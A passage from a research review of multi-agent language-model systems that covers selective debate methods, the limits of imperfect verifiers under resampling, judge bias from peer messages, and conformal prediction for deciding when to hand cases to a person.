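| Random critics | 11.5% | 31.8% |
| PEAR | 9.6% | 33.9% |

In an ablation with three smaller open models, removing T lowered average accuracy from 65.7% to 60.4%, and removing I lowered it to 60.3%. Removing L, the filter on doubtful critics, lowered accuracy more than removing either T or I, so L appears to matter most.

The size of PEAR's advantage is uncertain. On the full versions of two tests, it beat the best fixed layout by only 0.8 to 3.9 points. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The full method scores 65.7% in the ablation but averages 69.5% in the main results for the same three models. PEAR's score with Qwen2.5-14B on the full MATH-500 is 44.2% in one table and 48.6% in another.

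### Writing advice for a specific peer

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of ordinary debate, which is that agents can read all the answers but none has the task of examining a particular peer's reasoning. Its method, TrueMAD, still shows every agent all the answers, but before each revision every agent also writes separate advice to each of the others. The advice may support the peer's reasoning, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Each agent reads the advice addressed to it before revising.

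Four agents need 4 × 3 = 12 extra model calls before each revision. With five rounds of answers, TrueMAD uses 68 calls per question, compared with 20 for ordinary debate. Bao and colleagues therefore ran two controls with the same number of extra calls. In one, the model wrote 12 general notes about the answers, and each agent received three at random. In the other, each agent received three critiques it had written of its own answer. In a third control, they used no extra calls and only told agents to evaluate their peers' answers.

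The table gives the average accuracy of individual agents after the last round, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the model.

| What was added to debate | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Instruction to evaluate peers | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| General notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Self-critiques | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Advice to specific peers | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

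Advice to specific peers improved accuracy by 3.6 points on average. About 1 point of that gain came from general notes and about 2.6 from directing the advice at a particular peer. This fits the evidence from pipelines that a warning works best when it identifies the exact error. The differences are modest given that they come from three runs on tests of 90 to 200 questions. Bao and colleagues also caution that each method started from its own set of initial answers, so the comparison is not conclusive.

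Most of the gain came from questions that most of the agents initially got wrong. When at most one of the four agents was initially right, final accuracy rose from 7.6% to 14.7% on AIME, from 9.8% to 17.2% on GPQA-Diamond and from 6.6% to 15.7% on TruthfulQA. When at least three were initially right, accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

Hao and colleagues found that a single correct agent seldom leads a peer to correct its answer. Advice reduces this problem. In ordinary debate on AIME, when exactly one agent was right, at least two were right in the next round 25% of the time. With advice, this rose to 55%. The increases were smaller on the other tests, GPQA-Diamond (25% to 32%) and TruthfulQA (14% to 25%).

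Advice also helped in a version of the debate where each agent used its own problem-solving strategy, such as identifying general principles before answering. Adding advice raised accuracy from 56.1% to 62.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 77.8% to 81.5% on TruthfulQA.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

ConfMAD, DAR, PEAR and TrueMAD all work without retraining the language model, but their tests differ too much to rank them.

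| | ConfMAD | DAR | PEAR | TrueMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 | Four open models, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters | Four open models, 8 to 30 billion parameters; GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-30B-A3B; two other models on AIME only |
| Average gain over ordinary debate | 3.6 points | 2.1 to 9.7 points, depending on the model | 5.7 points on the question samples | 3.5 points, after a vote |
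| Cost compared with ordinary debate | Same number of calls | 6% to 32% fewer messages, but an extra call for the filter | 12% fewer tokens than all-to-all debate | 3.4 times as many calls |
| Vote without discussion | Not among the baselines | Yes, over four initial answers | Yes, at a tenth of the cost or less | Not among the baselines |
| Harmful and beneficial revisions | Counts corrections only | Main results give accuracy only | Separate rates | Ratio of the two rates |

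PEAR used about 32,300 tokens per question, while a vote over repeated samples from one agent used at most 3,100. PEAR averaged 74.8% and the vote 58.6%, but PEAR's token budget would allow at least ten times as many samples for the vote.

Single agents' low scores in that study also complicate the comparison. Qwen2.5-14B alone scored only 25.5% on the MATH-500 sample. Feng and colleagues limited each call to 512 tokens, which could cut off a long solution before it reached an answer. A debate gives agents more calls to finish a solution, so some of its lead over the vote may come from the extra tokens.

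TrueMAD divides the chance that an agent corrects a wrong answer by the chance that it abandons a right one. Advice raised this ratio from 0.85 to 1.96 on AIME and from 4.31 to 4.81 on TruthfulQA. Revisions therefore became more favourable, but the increase could come from agents correcting more errors, abandoning fewer right answers or both.

None of the four studies tested a group whose agents reconsidered their answers without reading their peers' answers. TrueMAD's self-critiques come closest, but those agents still read all the other answers. In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, groups that reconsidered without reading peers' answers beat ordinary debate. A selective method that improves on ordinary debate by 3 to 6 points could therefore still do worse than a system that uses less compute and has no discussion.

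## What does checking by tests, tools or another model add?

Outside checks add most when they use information the agents lack, such as a program's output or the text of a source. Another language model can also be a useful check. On hard mathematics problems, 55% of the answers accepted by a single judge were right, compared with 93% of those accepted by a structured review with five agents. But when a check sometimes accepts wrong answers, retrying until an answer passes does not make that answer more reliable.

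### What makes a check independent

Confidence and agreement come from the models that produced the answers, so they tend to miss errors those models share. A check is independent if its mistakes have little to do with the agents' mistakes. Suppose three agents agree that a program sorts lists correctly, but when the system runs it on the list 3, 1, 2, the program returns the list unchanged. This result is evidence the agents did not have when they agreed, and it does not depend on their judgment.

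*When Debate Helps* (2026) prompts each agent in a debate to verify its previous answer against its peers' answers and to note the most important agreement or disagreement. Such a prompt may make agents read more carefully, but it gives them no information from outside the discussion.

Tests can also lack independence from the program they check. If a model misreads a task and then writes both the program and the tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

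### Four kinds of verifier

| Verifier | What acceptance shows | Where it is available | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from formal rules | Mathematics and software with a formal statement | The formal statement may not match the question |
| Executed tests | The program gave the expected output on the tested inputs | Code and database queries | Other inputs, or the tests themselves |
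| Source lookup | The source contains the quotation or fact | Questions about documents or databases | The source, or the conclusion drawn from it |
| Separate model | Another model judged the answer to be right | Almost any task | Anything the judge also gets wrong |

**Proof checkers** are programs that accept a proof in a formal language only if every step is valid. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats them as oracles, meaning that they never accept a wrong proof. An oracle may reject a right answer or run out of time, but the system can then try again. The main obstacle is that someone must first write the problem in a formal language. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) points out that most of the mathematics behind open problems has not been written that way.

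**Executed tests** cover only the inputs someone thought to include. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that they can miss unusual cases. Automatic checks of mathematical answers often recognise only some valid answers.

**Source lookup** can be as simple as checking quotations, as in the debates of Chen, Niu and colleagues. Their check could not show whether a quotation supported the debater's conclusion.

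**Separate models** can judge almost any answer, but their approval is the weakest evidence of the four. For example, the Gemini detector in Gong and colleagues' pipelines helped on some tasks but hurt on another.

### The limit of an imperfect verifier

Let p be the share of candidate answers that are right, T the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An accepted answer is then right with probability

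pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose 10% of candidate answers are right and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 185 accepted answers, or 51%, are right.

A system could respond to each rejection by generating another answer. Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, which is 18.5% here. The chance that attempt k is both right and the first one accepted is (1 − a)^(k−1) × pT. Adding this up over all possible attempts gives

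pT × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = pT / a,

which is again 51%. Resampling is still useful, because it raises the system's accuracy from 10% to 51% at an average cost of 5.4 attempts. But further attempts cannot raise it above 51%, because each one gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer.

Only better candidates or a better verifier can raise this limit. If 10% of candidates are right, the verifier must accept right answers at 81 times the rate it accepts wrong ones for 90% of accepted answers to be right. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers could then accept at most about 1.2% of wrong ones.

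*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses a range of verifiers for programming problems, including artificial ones that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If 10% of candidate programs are right, then even if these verifiers accepted every right one, only 13%, 18% or 31% of the programs they accepted would be right.

Some verifiers give a score, which lets the designer set a stricter cutoff. A stricter cutoff raises the limit if right answers are more common among the highest scores. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that accuracy on a given question depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots T against F for every cutoff. The paper also finds that, for the same compute, resampling until an answer passes is more accurate than generating N answers and choosing the highest-scoring one, but with unlimited compute both methods reach the same accuracy.

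That final accuracy depends on the ratio of T to F at the strictest cutoffs. If right answers are 20 times as likely as wrong ones to get a top score, and 10% of candidates are right, the limit is 20 / (20 + 9), or 69%. AUROC averages over all cutoffs, so it does not determine this ratio. Dorner et al. also show that results with few attempts generally cannot predict results with many.

### When more attempts make results worse

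Stroebl and colleagues tested resampling on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated at least 200 programs per task with each model, checked them with the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Weaker models produced more of these programs. Some weaker models were so unreliable that even with unlimited attempts they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

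People wrote the tests in this experiment, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how model-written tests would change the results. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit on resampling applies to any model with an imperfect verifier.

They then gave a reward of 1 for each accepted program that was correct and a penalty of up to 8 for each one that was wrong. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty was high, the best number could be zero, meaning the system did better by not answering.

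More attempts can hurt because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on 50 easy questions and 1% of the time on 50 hard ones, and the verifier has the same acceptance rates as before. The table shows the average result for these 100 questions.

| Maximum attempts per question | Accepted answers | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7 | 24.2 | 7.5 | +16.8 |
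| 3 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 17.5 | +24.1 |
| 10 | 84.1 | 48.2 | 35.9 | +12.3 |
| Unlimited | 100.0 | 49.6 | 50.4 | −0.8 |

The verifier usually accepts an answer to an easy question within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard questions, where only 9% of accepted answers are right. Repeated rejection is therefore a sign that an answer accepted later is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after three attempts and leave the remaining questions unanswered.

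### Adding a second verifier

A second verifier helps to the extent that it rejects wrong answers the first one accepted. In the example where 10% of candidates are right, also requiring approval from a second verifier with the same acceptance rates and independent errors would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 51% to 91%. If the second verifier accepted half of the wrong answers that passed the first, the share would be 67%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 51%.

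A tool that takes little compute can serve as one of two verifiers. *T1* (2025) uses tools to filter out wrong solutions from small language models before another verifier scores the rest. It proves, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that rejecting more of the wrong solutions makes the final choice more accurate.

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifiers in a proof-search system. All three had to approve each claimed proof. The system's agents worked on an open problem in error-correcting codes, finding the largest fraction of the communication that an adversary can erase while the receiver still recovers the message.

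In three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, the verifiers reviewed 12 claimed proofs and never approved one unanimously. But unanimous approval was impossible in 10 of the 12 cases, because the Claude verifier returned an error or a response that the program could not read. The system recorded these failures as rejections, so its operators could not tell whether the verifier had rejected a proof or failed to run properly.

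Treating an error as a rejection and requiring unanimity are each reasonable precautions, but together they made approval almost impossible. If three working verifiers each independently accepted 95% of correct proofs, they would unanimously accept 86% of them. If one verifier failed in 10 of 12 cases, that rate would fall to 14%. Xu and colleagues recommend recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator when a verifier abstains.

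The reviews also show the risk of using a single model as the judge. Gemini approved three claimed solutions that GPT rejected, and described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined the three proofs, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether a second review by Gemini would have caught the same problems as GPT's review.

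Another error came from reusing the reviews. The system stored short mathematical results, or lemmas, in a library for later agents, and it extracted them from reviews as well as proofs. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from criticism of rejected proofs. One was a correction of a faulty calculation, which the system stored without recording that it was part of a refutation. In 11.8% of the library's answers, later agents received at least one lemma taken from such criticism, though Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this harmed the agents' work.

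### Requiring positive evidence

Sun, Xu and colleagues built a review system for competition mathematics that accepts an answer only when there is positive evidence for it (*When Wrong Answers Look Right*). *VeRA* (2026), which reports an evaluation with the same figures, describes the procedure. Five copies of GPT-5.2 examine each candidate answer without the answer key. Each has a different task: checking the algebra, checking whether theorems apply, solving the problem independently, checking boundary cases, or cross-checking the calculations.

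1. Each agent lists ways the answer could be wrong, makes its own check and considers the strongest opposing argument.
2. It marks the answer as supported by evidence, refuted by evidence, or neither.
3. In each further round, it sees the votes and unresolved disagreements. It must respond to an opposing claim and make a new check. There are up to five rounds, and a unanimous vote can end the review after the second.
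4. The system accepts the answer only if at least three agents mark it as supported.

Under this rule, failing to find a mistake is not enough for approval. The test used 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| | Single judge | Five-agent review |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 58 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
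| Accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Model calls per candidate | 1 | Up to 25 |

The single judge classified 73% of the candidates correctly, barely better than the 70% it would have got by rejecting them all. The review accepted far fewer wrong answers and more right ones, so it was not simply stricter.

Some of the improvement came from checking repeatedly. Sun and colleagues report that most of the remaining reduction in wrong acceptances came from requiring positive evidence and from using different roles. Huang, Li and colleagues found that different prompting styles did little to make copies of one model fail on different questions. The roles in Sun and colleagues' study may have worked better because each required a different check, such as testing boundary cases.

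The 92.5% figure also depends on the share of candidates that were right, which was 30%. If only 10% were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, 76% of the answers the review accepted would be right, compared with 24% of those the single judge accepted.

The review still rejected 21 of the 58 right answers on average. Some solutions were hard to check, some received incorrect objections, and others had mixed evidence and did not get the three votes needed. The method is therefore better suited to selecting reliable training data, where losing right answers does little harm, than to a system that must answer every question.

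### What a judge gets to read

A judge's independence also depends on whether it sees the agents' discussion. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) showed judges the same answers with and without the peer messages that the answering agent had read. Four small open models answered 1,500 questions from three tests and also acted as judges. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers from one of the tests, TruthfulQA.

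The answers themselves changed with what the peers said, as in the earlier experiments by Qu and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, a text classifier estimated the probability that each answer endorsed a chosen false claim. The average was 14% without peers and 33% when all the peers made that claim, but it fell only to 9% when all the peers were right.

Seeing the peers also changed how judges rated identical answers, and the direction of the change differed between judges. Guerra and colleagues measured this by fitting a statistical model with a number γ for each judge. A positive γ means that the judge gives higher ratings when it sees peers that are unanimously right and lower ratings when it sees peers that are unanimously wrong. A negative γ means the opposite.

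On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for the other four judges. For Mistral, seeing correct peers multiplied the odds of a higher rating by e^0.64, or about 1.9, and seeing incorrect peers roughly halved those odds. The measure does not include whether the answer agreed with the peers, so it cannot show whether a judge was following the peers.

A gate that accepts answers above a fixed rating could accept or reject the same answer depending on which judge rates it. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer before reading the discussion, then record whether reading it changes the rating.

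Hiding the discussion removes this influence, but it does not make the judge accurate. Without peer messages, the four small judges had an agreement score of 0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rated known right answers 4 or 5 out of 5 in 73.3% of cases, compared with 97.5% when they could see the correct answer. A judge's high accuracy when given the answer key is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a running system.

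### Finding an error and repairing it

A verifier that rejects an answer does not supply the right one. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studies this gap in debates and in models that review their own answers. It counts every change of answer as a "detection" and then checks whether the new answer is right. This measure is rough because a model can also change its answer by chance or write the same answer in a different form.

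In all 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of changes ended in a wrong answer. The table shows five of the debates, which had three agents and five rounds.

| Model and test | Answers changed | Changes that ended wrong | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
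| GPT-4.1, hard MATH-500 questions | 9.2% | 78.7% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA-Diamond | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA-Diamond | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

Nilayam and colleagues predict that adding agents or rounds cannot improve accuracy as long as most changed answers end up wrong. The AIME result does not fit this prediction. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged, and only overturning a right answer lowers it, so even a low rate of successful repairs can help if most changes start from wrong answers.

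The paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, but its other figures suggest a much higher share. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers on GPQA-Diamond, it changed 126 of about 580, and about 43 of the new answers were right. Accuracy still fell by 2 points, or about 12 answers, so about 55 of the changes must have replaced a right answer, unless answers that the program could not parse explain part of the drop.

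Finding an error does not repair it, so a system also needs a plan for rejected answers. It could hand the case to a person or switch to a different model, as Gong and colleagues did with flagged messages.

### When checking has a price

Checks take time and money, so agents may skip them. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested this with a game where a team of four agents must submit a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to check another agent's part. A wrong password eliminates the agent that submits it. If no one submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

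Checking is worthwhile only when an error is likely enough. Suppose an agent with four coins is about to submit the password, and one teammate's part is wrong with probability e. A check leaves the agent with three coins, while submitting without one is worth 4(1 − e) coins on average. Checking is better only if 3 > 4(1 − e), so e must be above 25%. This calculation ignores the delay from checking and any errors in the other parts.

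Three agents in each team ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when it was wrong. Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents that did not. The last two columns come from separate games in which the scripted teammate sometimes failed.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable teammate | Survival, unreliable teammate | Eliminations because no one submitted |
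|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 84.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 83.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 83.4% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 74.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 74.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 43.8% | 99% |

The first four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% when the teammate was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking and had the lowest survival rate, and its failures almost always happened because no one submitted a password. The game is designed to penalize delay, and the models differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that too much checking caused the low survival rate.

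A teammate's past reliability is evidence about the teammate in general, but it does not show whether its current answer is correct. When a scripted teammate failed twice after three reliable games, Claude Opus increased its checks from 1.33 to 2.51 per game, but only after the failures began. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models responded to a single early failure by checking the whole team.

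The timing of failures also mattered. After failures in the first two games, Claude Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5, it aimed only 24% at that teammate, about the same as without any failures.

These results come from simple arithmetic puzzles and only 5 to 10 runs per condition with memory. They suggest that designers should not let agents decide whether to run important checks, because a teammate's good record can lead agents to stop checking its work just before it fails.

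### Missing and faulty checks in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of seven multi-agent systems working on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and problems with verifying or ending the task. The verification failures include skipping a check, checking only part of the result, and approving a wrong result.

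*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and that adding a check of the overall objective, meaning whether the result does what the user wanted, gave a 15.6% improvement. A chess program, for example, can run without errors and still allow illegal moves.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a breakdown of recorded failures that attributes about 42% to design, 37% to misalignment and the remaining 21% or so to verification and ending the task. These shares describe where failures arose, so a good final check could also catch failures from the other two categories, such as a wrong result that began with a vague instruction.

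*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that carry out investigations and compares failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, a wrong result was approved in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 94% and 50%. Part of this gap is true by definition, because a run that ends with an approved wrong answer counts as a failure. But half of gpt-oss-120b's successful runs also included a faulty check, so a correct final answer does not show that the verifier works.

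Systems in which each agent has private information can have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists cases in which an agent accepts another's confirmation without checking it, and cases in which an agent detects a problem but nothing happens as a result. A better verifier would not solve the second problem. The system also needs a rule that stops it from acting on an answer that has failed a check.

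## Can a system guarantee its error rate, and when should it hand a case to a person?

A system can guarantee how often a shortlist of answers contains the right one, as long as new cases resemble those used to set it up. If it acts only when the shortlist holds a single answer and hands every other case to a person, this also limits how often it acts on a wrong answer. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so results on uncertain cases can be much worse. It can also fail when agents read each other's output, if the set-up cases didn't reflect that influence.

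### How conformal prediction builds a shortlist

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a prediction set, a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The split version sets aside some questions with known answers, called calibration questions. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. The system answers n calibration questions and gives a probability to every option.
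2. For each question, the designer calculates the score s = 1 − (probability of the right answer). A high score means that the system gave the right answer little support.
3. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
4. On a new question, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
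5. If the set holds one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a person.

With 99 calibration questions, q is the 90th lowest score. The right answer to a new question also has a score, which makes 100. If the new question is the same kind as the others, the right answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer.

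This argument assumes that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. Random draws from one pool of questions meet this condition. The 90% guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

### One question with four options

In this example with made-up numbers, the threshold is 0.85, so the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. Three agents discuss a question whose right answer is B, and the system averages the probabilities they state.

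| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 80% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Agent 2 | 75% | 20% | 3% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 70% | 25% | 3% | 2% |
| Average | 75% | 20% | 3% | 2% |

All three agents favour A, so a majority vote would return A without flagging a problem. The prediction set is {A, B}, so the system escalates the case to a person, who has two options to consider instead of four. If each agent had given B only 5% and moved the rest of B's probability to A, the set would have contained only A and the system would have acted on a wrong answer.

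### From coverage to an error rate

Coverage is the share of questions whose prediction set contains the right answer. A system that acts only on single-answer sets can be wrong only when the set misses the right answer. If the target coverage is 1 − α, then on average

share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong ≤ α.

This limit applies to all questions, including those the system escalates. If the system acts on a share c of questions, its error rate on those questions is at most α / c. With a target of 95%, a system that acts on half of all questions could be wrong on up to 10% of those, and one that acts on only 6% could be wrong on up to 83%. The true rate may be far lower, but the designer has to measure it.

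### Escalating cases after a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied this method to debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered alone, then three more times, each after reading a summary of the previous round. The system averaged their stated probabilities. The main experiment used 8,312 MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects, half for calibration and half for testing, with a separate threshold for each subject and round.

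With a target of 95%, coverage ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across subjects, rounds and two further benchmarks, which is about as close to the target as chance variation allows. With a different group of models, coverage in physics was only 90.5% to 92.6%.

The models initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and on 24% of these they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions they had agreed on from the start, the debates ended in a wrong consensus on 586 of 4,158 questions. For 81.9% of these 586, the final prediction set contained more than one answer, so the system would have escalated the question.

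The same rule would also have escalated 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the models agreed on the right answer. A person would therefore receive about 1,575 unanimous answers, about 30% of them wrong. About 4% of the unanimous answers that the rule would not have escalated were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

| Subject | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged | Average size of the final set, out of 10 |
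|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.01 |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 1.27 |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% | 1.81 |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 3.84 |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 4.13 |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.91 |

The overall 81.9% combines subjects where the rule performs very differently. In law, it flags nearly every unanimous answer, right or wrong, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell them apart. The final threshold for law kept any option with an average probability of at least 0.3%. In mathematics, the rule flagged only 4 of 35 wrong answers. The group was already right on 94% of questions in that subject, so single-answer sets were almost enough to reach the 95% target.

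A simple cutoff detected wrong consensus about as well as the conformal rule. Wang and colleagues also escalated every case in which the top answer had an average probability below 95%, a rule that needs no calibration questions. It flagged 79.4% of wrong consensus and 26.8% of right consensus. It missed about 15 more wrong answers than the conformal rule but sent about 175 fewer right ones to a person. The advantage of conformal prediction is therefore its coverage guarantee and shortlist.

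### Stopping early and stricter targets

Wang and colleagues also tested a system that stopped as soon as the prediction set held one answer. In law, 90.0% of the answers it gave before the last round were right, compared with 67.9% when the debate stopped as soon as the models agreed. But the system reached a single answer on only 6.2% of law questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to this selectivity, not to better reasoning.

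The guarantee does not cover this version, because each threshold gives 95% coverage when the system always stops at that round. A system that stops as soon as a single answer remains has several chances to exclude the right answer, much as retrying gives an imperfect verifier several chances to accept a wrong one.

With a 99% target, debate can make the shortlist less useful. In physics, the average set grew from 7.5 of the ten options before discussion to 8.3 afterwards, although accuracy rose from 84% to 90%. The models also became more confident in their remaining wrong answers, which left the right answers to those questions with so little probability that the threshold had to admit almost every option.

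### When the thresholds come from answers given alone

A designer might instead set the threshold using answers that models give alone, then let the models read one another's messages. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested this on questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, using four small open models and simulated peers.

| Peers | Coverage with a 90% target | Coverage with a 95% target |
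|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 95% |
| All wrong | 74% | 86% |
| Mixed | 94% | 99% |
| All right | 94% | Nearly 100% |

Hu and Su illustrate the failure with a set that includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 42%. When the model works alone, it gives the right answer a probability of 55%, so the set includes it. After the model reads its peers' wrong answer, the probability of the right answer falls to 25% and that of the wrong answer rises to 70%. The set now contains only the wrong answer, although the question hasn't changed.

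The loss of coverage depends only on right answers that cross the threshold. If s(0) is the score of the right answer when the model works alone and s(1) is its score after the model reads its peers, then

loss of coverage = P( s(0) ≤ q < s(1) ) − P( s(1) ≤ q < s(0) ).

The first term is the share of questions on which the right answer leaves the set, and the second is the share on which it enters. In one run where all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, these shares were 19.8% and 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

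Two standard corrections did not solve this. One gives more weight to calibration questions of the kinds that have become more common. Here the questions are the same, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't change. The other sets a separate threshold for each model, but with a 90% target, coverage when peers were wrong was still only 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B. Gemma-2-9B, which seldom changes its answer, stayed at 90%.

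A designer can test for this weakness before choosing a model. Hu and Su found that models generally lost more coverage if they changed more of their answers when peers gave wrong ones, even when the two measurements came from different tasks. A model's accuracy or confidence when working alone did not reliably predict the loss. Each comparison included only six models, so the test can help a designer rank candidates but cannot show that any of them is safe.

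### Why the average hides the worst cases

Hu and Su also built a pooled system that averages the four models' probabilities. They sorted the questions by the probability it assigned to the right answer when the models worked alone.

| Questions, from least to most support for the right answer | Coverage without peers | Coverage when all peers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 13% | 24% |
| Next 10% | 87% | 47% |
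| Next 20% | 100% | 71% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97% |
| All questions | 90% | 76% |

Even without peers, the 90% coverage was an average over all questions, not the chance of coverage for each one. Nearly all the misses fell in the lowest tenth, because the threshold lies close to that group's upper edge. Wrong peers reduced coverage most in the next tenth, where the right answer had only just qualified and a small drop in its probability could remove it. Coverage fell little in the highest group, where the margin was much larger.

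Monitoring average coverage can therefore miss a serious failure. In one test, wrong peers appeared on only a tenth of the questions, all ones where the system was unsure. Coverage fell from 92% to 52% on those questions, but only from 90% to 86% overall.

The pooled results come from 300 questions, so each tenth contains only about 30. The 47% figure varied by about 21 points between random splits of the data. When tested separately, each of the four models also lost between 10 and 51 points of coverage in the corresponding group.

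### When the system acts on the peers' answer

Escalation is meant to catch the errors that peers cause. Hu and Su looked at questions on which wrong peers had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and counted how often the prediction set held only the wrong answer, which would make the system act on it instead of escalating. This happened in 12% of these cases for the pooled system, 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2% for Gemma, and 71% for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B was the largest model tested and the most confident before it saw any peers, so neither size nor initial confidence protected it.

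The pooled system's 12% looks mild partly because the system escalated most cases. It acted on 9% of questions with wrong peers, compared with 45% without peers. Each split had about 150 test questions, so 9% is about 14 actions, and about eight of those used a wrong answer that the peers had caused. This rough calculation from small numbers suggests that more than half of the answers the system still acted on were wrong.

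These results do not contradict the 81.9% from Wang and colleagues, who set their thresholds on answers the models gave after reading their peers' answers, so the calibration data already included the usual effects of discussion. Hu and Su used the same rule for acting or escalating but set its threshold on answers the models gave alone. The two studies suggest that designers should calibrate the whole system under the conditions in which it will run.

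### The repair that restores coverage

Hu and Su found one repair that worked. They set the threshold using answers that the models gave when exposed to the same wrong peers. Coverage returned to 90%, and it rose from 47% to 84% in the group that wrong peers had harmed most. Among overturned answers, the share on which the system acted wrongly fell from 12% to under 3%.

However, the system escalated many more questions and acted on only 3.6% of them. The minimum probability for an option to enter the set fell from 10.3% to 0.9%, so the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The shortlist also helped reviewers less, since it ruled out fewer than one option on average.

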